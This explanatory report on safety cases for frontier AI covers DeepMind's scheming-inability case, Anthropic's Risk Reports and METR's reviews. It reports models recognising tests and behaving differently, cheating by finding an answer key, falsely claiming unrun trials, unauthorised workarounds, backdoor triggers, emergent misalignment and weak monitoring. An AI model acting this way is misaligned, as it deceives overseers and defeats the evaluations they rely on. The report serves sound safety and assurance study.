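The reviewers also inferred that DeepMind had accepted its own defeaters as residual doubts, since it still expected the case to hold. But DeepMind had not estimated the risk from each defeater or explained why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers therefore considered the case incomplete and did not try to assess overall confidence in it.

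The published review includes no reply from DeepMind to these criticisms. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

### Choosing which doubts to investigate first

A case like this can attract dozens of defeaters, and a developer may have only weeks to deal with them. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues proposed a way to put them in order. Engineers should start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that could force the biggest changes to the case or the system. They rank the rest with a score:

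score = (probability + impact) / effort

Here probability is the chance that the defeater is right, and impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if engineers refuted it. Engineers can also give each term a weight. With equal weights and invented numbers, two defeaters from the cyberattack case come out like this:

| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
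| New kinds of attack may go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| The company may not follow its shutdown plan under pressure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

So the engineers would investigate undetected attacks first, which seems sensible. But adding probability and impact can produce strange rankings. A defeater with a probability of 0.9, an effort of 0.6 and no effect on confidence would score 1.5 and rank first. Multiplying probability by impact would give it a score of zero. Barrett and colleagues note that the weights matter a great deal and advise teams to test how much the ranking depends on them.

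To estimate the probabilities, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel gave estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough.

The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The panel then estimated the probability of eight defeaters to the cyberattack case. It put seven of them between 62 and 73 percent, and the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19 percent.

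The answers changed little when the researchers repeated the process ten times, so the method is repeatable. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and can share the same mistakes. Seven similar estimates also give a developer little help in choosing between defeaters. Performance on questions about public events may not carry over to questions about how a particular company would behave under pressure.

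Neither the score nor the panel can account for a defeater nobody has thought of, and the cyberattack template shows why this limitation is hard to avoid. Testers cannot measure a model's ability to carry out a kind of attack nobody understands yet, so for new kinds of attack the template relies on monitoring after release instead of an inability argument. But monitoring might miss such an attack, and engineers can't convincingly assess the risk from an attack they cannot describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience so that, whatever the attack turns out to be, people can limit the damage and recover.

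### A robot company tries to reuse the case

Most organisations that use a frontier model did not build it. In an August 2026 trial, Barrett and colleagues examined whether such a customer could rely on the developer's safety case. They invented RobotCorp, a company that makes robots that work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Four people spent 12 weeks playing the company's safety experts and decision-makers.

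RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's case, for three reasons. The case assumed Google's oversight, but a customer buys the model without the people and procedures that supervise it at Google. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Finally, many of the defeaters remained unresolved. The team concluded that DeepMind's case was not purely an inability argument, because it held only if the oversight worked.

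The team then narrowed the plan from general use of the model to a coding agent for the product development team. Later it replaced the decision to deploy with the less risky decision of whether to invest in further safeguards and evidence. The revised case would cover three months, and a new version of the model would lose permission to add code until the company had checked it again.

The team compared the case with British government guidance on employees who harm their own organisation, and found two possibilities they had left out: the AI might influence employees to do harm, or help another malicious person gain access to systems and data. Borrowing a list from a different field is an easy way to look for missing hazards, though the team ran out of time to follow these up.

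The trial cannot show that RobotCorp's revised plan would have been safe, because the team did not collect evidence that the new safeguards worked. Nor is it an independent check on the earlier review's criticisms, because Stephen Barrett led both. But the case itself clearly shows that Google's circumstances differ from a customer's.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply safety cases that state the conditions of use and that customers can build on, as suppliers of safety-critical parts do in other industries. A true inability argument would suit this purpose because it would hold regardless of who used the model. But they doubt such arguments will remain possible for the most capable models, citing a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence of stealth and situational awareness.

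### What developers publish

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments about its own models, beginning with a pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In February 2026, Anthropic issued the first regular Risk Report under a new version of its safety policy.

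Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a full safety case. Its misalignment section makes eight main claims. The first is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how the company trained and tested the models and how it would limit any harm. The seventh, that "threat modeling is sufficient", closely resembles the sideclaim that a hazard list is complete. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes, or dangerous capabilities appearing suddenly as models grow.

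The inability claims are becoming harder to support because they need tests that the model fails, and developers are running out of suitable ones for AI research. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It adds that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had become saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to reveal a limit. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

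### What outside reviewers found

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments in 2026 and sometimes accepted the conclusion while criticising the reasons. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But it worried that the model might have recognised that it was being tested, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, so they could have missed more. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

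In May, METR (2026) criticised the part of the February report about whether models could automate research. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of people who used the model, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

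These reviews were useful, but some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A developer cannot cite weeks of safe public use when it is deciding whether to release a model.

The reviews also varied in how much the reviewers could see. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

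METR had much greater access for two assessments it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can read METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning, although allowing such checks is one of the main purposes of a safety case.

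Google, Meta and OpenAI have started to allow similar scrutiny. They joined Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

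### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far drawn more on companies' safety frameworks than on safety cases. A framework describes how a company plans to manage risks, so a company can publish one without arguing that any particular model is safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The California law has required large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and the New York law will impose similar duties from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

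The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315, a law of July 2026, as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits, which begin in 2028, will do more to uncover overlooked hazards if auditors can challenge a developer's reasons for thinking a model is safe, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case did, than if auditors only check that the developer followed its own framework.

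## Which of these practices carry over to frontier AI

An auditor can challenge an AI developer's reasoning with methods that other industries have used for decades. But most of these methods rely on a property of pumps, reactors and aircraft that a model that learned its behaviour from data may not share.

| Method | What it relies on | What is different about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A description of how the system works | Nobody designs or writes down the rules the model learns |
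| Eliminative argumentation | Tests that can tell one possible fault from another | Different learned rules can pass all the same tests |
| Statistical testing | Tests that match real use, and a system that behaves the same in both | Uses keep changing, and models can often recognise tests |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Confidence from development that there are no dangerous faults | Developers have no record of fault-free models to point to |
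| Independent layers | Protections that seldom fail together | The checker is often a similar model |
| Learning from service | Failures that people survive, and designs that change slowly | Some failures may be irreversible, and new models arrive every few weeks |
| Defeaters, counter-cases and outside review | People who can follow and criticise the argument | Very little |

### Hazards in something nobody designed

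A HAZOP team works from design drawings. A language model's developers can describe its architecture, data and training method because they chose them, but training then sets billions of numbers automatically, and no document records the rules that result. Engineers can still analyse what surrounds the model, such as its tools, permissions and human supervisors, much as they would analyse an insulin pump, but their diagram does not show how the model itself works.

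Developers try to fill gaps in their knowledge of a model by watching what it does. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic had another AI model run about 4,100 investigations into how the new model behaves in unusual situations. The investigations drew on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by people. The card lists seven blind spots. For example, Anthropic ran most of the investigations in English, had limited coverage of very long tasks, and only approximated situations where several AI agents work together. Engineers could turn each blind spot into a defeater and investigate it, but they can't do that for blind spots missing from the list.

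Training can also produce hazards that few people would think to list. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should rule over humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

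The same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the examples requested it for a computer security class, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code. Betley and colleagues had not expected the effect. A hazard analysis of their training plan would surely have listed insecure code, but probably not hostility to humans.

This is a bigger problem for hazard analysis than for testing. Anyone who asks a few dozen ordinary questions will probably find a fault that appears in a fifth of the answers. The fault was less frequent on a wider set of questions, but still frequent enough for testers to find. Developers can therefore guard against this particular surprise by repeating broad tests after every round of training, however narrow.

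### Rules that agree until something changes

In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. The model gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions about half the time when the trigger was present, but less than 0.1 percent of the time when it was absent. Broad tests would not have caught this misalignment if the testers did not know the trigger.

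A model can also learn the wrong rule without anyone planting it. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. The agent learned to reach the coin, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" produced the same behaviour throughout training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

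Eliminative argumentation can deal with a rival rule like this once somebody has thought of it, because testers can move the coin and see what the model does. But a model might also behave differently in a test than in real use. Testers can't vary that directly, since whatever they do is a test, so they can only make their tests look more like real use.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, prove that an average score cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose half of a model's conversations are tests and half are real. One model behaves well in every test and badly in all real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. Both average 50 percent, although only the first behaves differently in tests. The proof assumes that the average includes real use, but most benchmarks contain none, so the first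 model would score 100 percent on them.

### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models classified 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

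The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's newest models each did better than the same company's older ones. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked. That is reasonable if the models answered honestly, but the researchers did not test whether they did.

A developer who counts only unprompted remarks about being tested could conclude that newer models recognise tests less often when they actually recognise them more often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When AISI asked after an interaction, the rate at which the models recognised tests rose from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 45.5 percent for Opus 4.6. The rate at which they mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent, according to *A Model Organism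 for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 made these remarks significantly more often than earlier models. It described awareness of tests in Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, as significant and "not always verbalized".

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its words. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates that activity into sentences. It found signs that the model recognised it was being tested on about 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark and 16 percent of the time in a test of destructive behaviour, but less than 1 percent of the time in real conversations. A tool that produced such signs at random would not show this gap.

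Evaluators have already had to discard or withhold results. Anthropic did not publish full results from a set of scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit crimes such as blackmail. It explained that the model had often said it was in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, October 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for a similar reason.

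### Whether recognition changes behaviour

There is direct evidence that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. However, a model that recognises a test may behave as it would in real use.

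Other evidence suggests a smaller problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on the models' behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests, though it treats the count as a lower limit.

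Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous. Anthropic's internal readings of Mythos 5.1 included cases in which the model appeared to regard a situation as fake and took a prohibited action. It might have behaved better if it had believed the consequences were real. A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every score is too good.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use invented numbers to show how much the correction could matter. A model schemes in 5 percent of test cases, and the developer's limit for real use is 10 percent. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the estimated rate in real use is 25 percent, and the model fails a limit it seemed to meet. This correction requires the 20-point figure, and nobody knows what that figure would be for a newly trained model.

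### Failure rates and prior confidence

The formulas for failure-free testing would be hard to apply even to a model that never recognised tests, because they require a random sample of real use. Anthropic instead chose scenarios that it thought would be revealing or dangerous. That is a better way to find faults, but it does not give a failure rate.

Even if the 4,100 investigations had been a random sample and a certain dangerous behaviour had never appeared, the 3/*n* formula would only put its rate below about 1 in 1,370, with 95 percent confidence. In a service with a million daily conversations, the behaviour could still happen up to about 730 times a day. The estimate would also go out of date as customers connected the model to new tools, or as attackers searched for requests that made it fail.

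A model's test score may also be misleading because the model cheated. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. AISI found that every model in one 2026 analysis tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tests.

Monitoring of real use is a better source for failure rates. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found unauthorised workarounds in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. Analysts could sort such cases into kinds and apply the Good–Turing rule to estimate how often a new kind will turn up. They would still miss any kind the monitor could not recognise, and they could collect the data only after people had started using the model.

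Conservative Bayesian inference has a more basic problem. It begins with *c*, the probability that a system has no dangerous faults, and aircraft makers justify a high *c* by pointing to how carefully they developed the software. AI developers know that their models have some faults. If *c* is the probability of no faults at all, it is zero, and the worst-case confidence stays at zero however many tests the model passes.

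A developer could define *c* more narrowly, as the probability that the model has no fault capable of causing a catastrophe. No released model has caused one so far, but earlier models were less capable, so their record is weak evidence about whether the next model could. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of a critical component, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. On that view, keeping better records would not give developers a value for *c*.

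### Models that check other models

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to trust the AI as little as possible and to surround it with checks they can trust more. This works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, writing a mathematical proof may be hard for a model, but a small conventional program can verify each line. No such program can decide whether a long email gives a customer sound advice, so developers often use a second AI model to check the first.

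In Anthropic's investigations, Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it questioned Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5 also judged the results. Anthropic checked its models' judgements for favouritism and found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts more leniently when told that a copy of Claude had written them, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10.

Shared blind spots are a more serious concern than favouritism. If two similar models both miss that an action is harmful, they agree, and the record shows nothing unusual. Knight and Leveson could measure this problem because they knew the right answer for every input. Researchers could similarly give models from several developers the same transcripts with known faults and count how often they all miss the same fault. They may also need better monitors, since Anthropic found weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor than earlier models.

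Limits on what a model can *do* carry over more easily. An AI agent without access to a company's bank account can't empty it, whatever rule the agent has learned and whether or not anybody foresaw the problem. A reactor's containment building offers a similar kind of protection. But restricting access also makes the agent less useful, so developers and customers are under constant pressure to relax the restrictions.

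### Learning from service when the model keeps changing

In aviation, a long service record can expose faults that the designers missed. AI companies collect experience faster than airlines do, because millions of people may use a new model in its first week. They can also withdraw or replace a model on their own servers within hours, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it.

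Aviation accumulates experience because aircraft designs change slowly. In the twelve weeks from 9 June to 1 September 2026, Anthropic published four system cards for new models. Rushby's explanation of aircraft certification starts with about six months of cautious early service. At Anthropic's pace, about six newer models would arrive before the first completed that period. Some of the first model's record would still be relevant to the newer ones, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much.

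Learning from service also requires people to survive the failures. Users as a population survive most mistakes in code or medical advice, but that would not be true of the worst harms developers worry about, such as a model helping somebody cause a pandemic. Useful lessons about those harms have to come from near misses.

Near misses have already led Anthropic to raise its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to incidents that came to light in cybersecurity tests. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still relied on the older rating.

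The new incident-reporting laws should produce more of this information. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours.

The California definition is narrow, however. It covers loss of control over a model, theft of a model, or tampering with one, if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The main near miss it includes is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Airlines, by contrast, must also report many failures that hurt nobody, which lets investigators find a fault before it kills someone. Under the California law, a developer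 could keep many comparable AI incidents to itself.

### How regulators treat machine-learned components

Aviation and nuclear regulators have begun to issue guidance on machine learning, mostly for components much narrower than frontier AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to data and training, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). Developers define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and watch for inputs outside them. The paper does not cover components that keep learning in service.

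The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning. It also recommends that the industry gain experience with low-risk uses before attempting riskier ones.

In a joint 2024 paper on AI, the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators advise developers to consider what would happen if the AI failed and how much it can do without a person, and to design the rest of the system to stay safe when the AI is wrong. Britain's existing limit on reliability claims for software would also apply, and an owner would struggle to justify a claim close to that limit for a trained model.

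The regulators' guidance suits a component that recognises runways in camera images, because engineers can say what a runway looks like and when the aircraft will need to find one. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a general assistant. A developer could apply the guidance to one use at a time, as the RobotCorp team did when it narrowed its plan to a coding agent for a single department.

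### How much evidence is enough for now

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* and call the alignment of opaque models an "intractable problem". They want developers to build systems that use AI safely, with external monitors, diverse components and a safe way to fail, instead of trying to make AI safe. They want regulators to judge the whole system in its setting rather than the model.

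Their position is strongest for a system with one purpose, because engineers can identify its hazards and decide how reliable it has to be. They acknowledge that it is harder to apply to an agent that can do almost any office job, where people may not be able to specify a correct result and the checker probably needs AI too. In 2025 they also considered superintelligence remote and thought regulators paid it too much attention. AI has advanced so quickly since then that policy can no longer safely assume superintelligence is remote, but their engineering advice doesn't depend on that assumption.

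Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a different criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI developers borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly write theirs for the decision to release a finished model, and argue that the model is safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. This argument would not be enough for a jet engine, which is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and for which tests are only part of the evidence.

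They also object to a proposal to turn successful AI safety cases into fixed standards. That would bring back the kind of prescriptive rules that Britain adopted safety cases to escape.

Evidence about development may be worth less for AI than for engines, though Feakins and colleagues are right that it is missing. Engineers know from long experience which design decisions make an engine safe. Emergent misalignment shows that AI researchers can't yet reliably predict what a small change in training will do. A complete record of training decisions would help investigators after a failure, but it might not have let anyone predict the failure.

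They also recognise that ordinary risk assessment breaks down if a model has even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity is effectively infinite. They suggest the ALARP principle, but weighing cost against risk also needs a finite estimate of the harm.

Developers who defend the current approach can reply that their claims are modest, because their inability arguments include some margin and cover only the few months until the next test. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either.

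Whether the margin is wide enough depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a developer sets the alert at half the dangerous level of some skill, and the skill doubles every six months. If a model scores just below the alert, the developer has about six months to retest. If the skill starts doubling every three months, the margin will run out before a four-month safety case expires. Retesting also repeats any weakness in the tests, so it gives little protection against a model that recognises them.

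The defence is reasonable for skills that models clearly lack even when testers give them good tools and strong encouragement. It weakens as models approach the dangerous level and stop failing the tests, as they have in AI research.

### What carries over, and what could fill the gaps

Defeaters, counter-cases, outside review and recorded residual doubts need almost no changes for frontier AI, because they apply to the argument rather than to the model's internals. The review of DeepMind's case used all of them. Barrett and colleagues (2025) added "contextual doubt" to the existing kinds of residual doubt. It covers outside conditions and assumptions about where people will use the model. Both change more often for an AI model than for a reactor.

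Developers could adopt these practices more fully without new science. Anthropic's list of blind spots contains seven doubts, which the company says it is working on. For each, it could also record how serious the doubt is, who accepted it, and what discovery would make the company reconsider. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log and a named risk owner for this purpose.

Speed is the main threat to such reviews, because a list of doubts protects people only if the person who signs it has thought about them. In their 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues warn that pressure to release models quickly, combined with AI-written documents, could produce safety cases that look coherent but that no person properly understands.

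Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the most promising source of evidence to fill the gaps that review cannot. In one of Anthropic's examples, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote a computer game and said that the new strategy had won in its trial runs, although it had no way to run the game. The natural language autoencoder described this passage as an invented experiment, which exposed the false statement without relying on the model to admit it.

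Anthropic mostly used the tool on transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, so the results are better evidence about known problems than about unknown ones. The tool is also a trained model that can be wrong. Other researchers have tried steering a model's internal activity so that the model behaves in a test as it would with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a success by Hua and colleagues, but they had trained their model to behave differently in tests, so they knew what to look for.

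Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The trial covered only one planted fault in one model, and the teams had reason to expect that something was wrong. But it measured whether people can find a fault that nobody has described to them, and the research on defeaters lacks experiments of this kind. The result also suggests that outside reviewers need much more than the ability to run tests.

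Staged release could supply some of the missing service record. Anthropic releases its newest model to the general public with extra safeguards, and gives only vetted users a version with fewer restrictions in fields such as biology. Developers could go further by starting with few users and limited permissions, then expanding both as evidence accumulates. This would resemble the first months of a new aircraft type, when few are flying. It would work only if the developer decided beforehand what evidence would justify each expansion, and if early failures were small enough to recover from.
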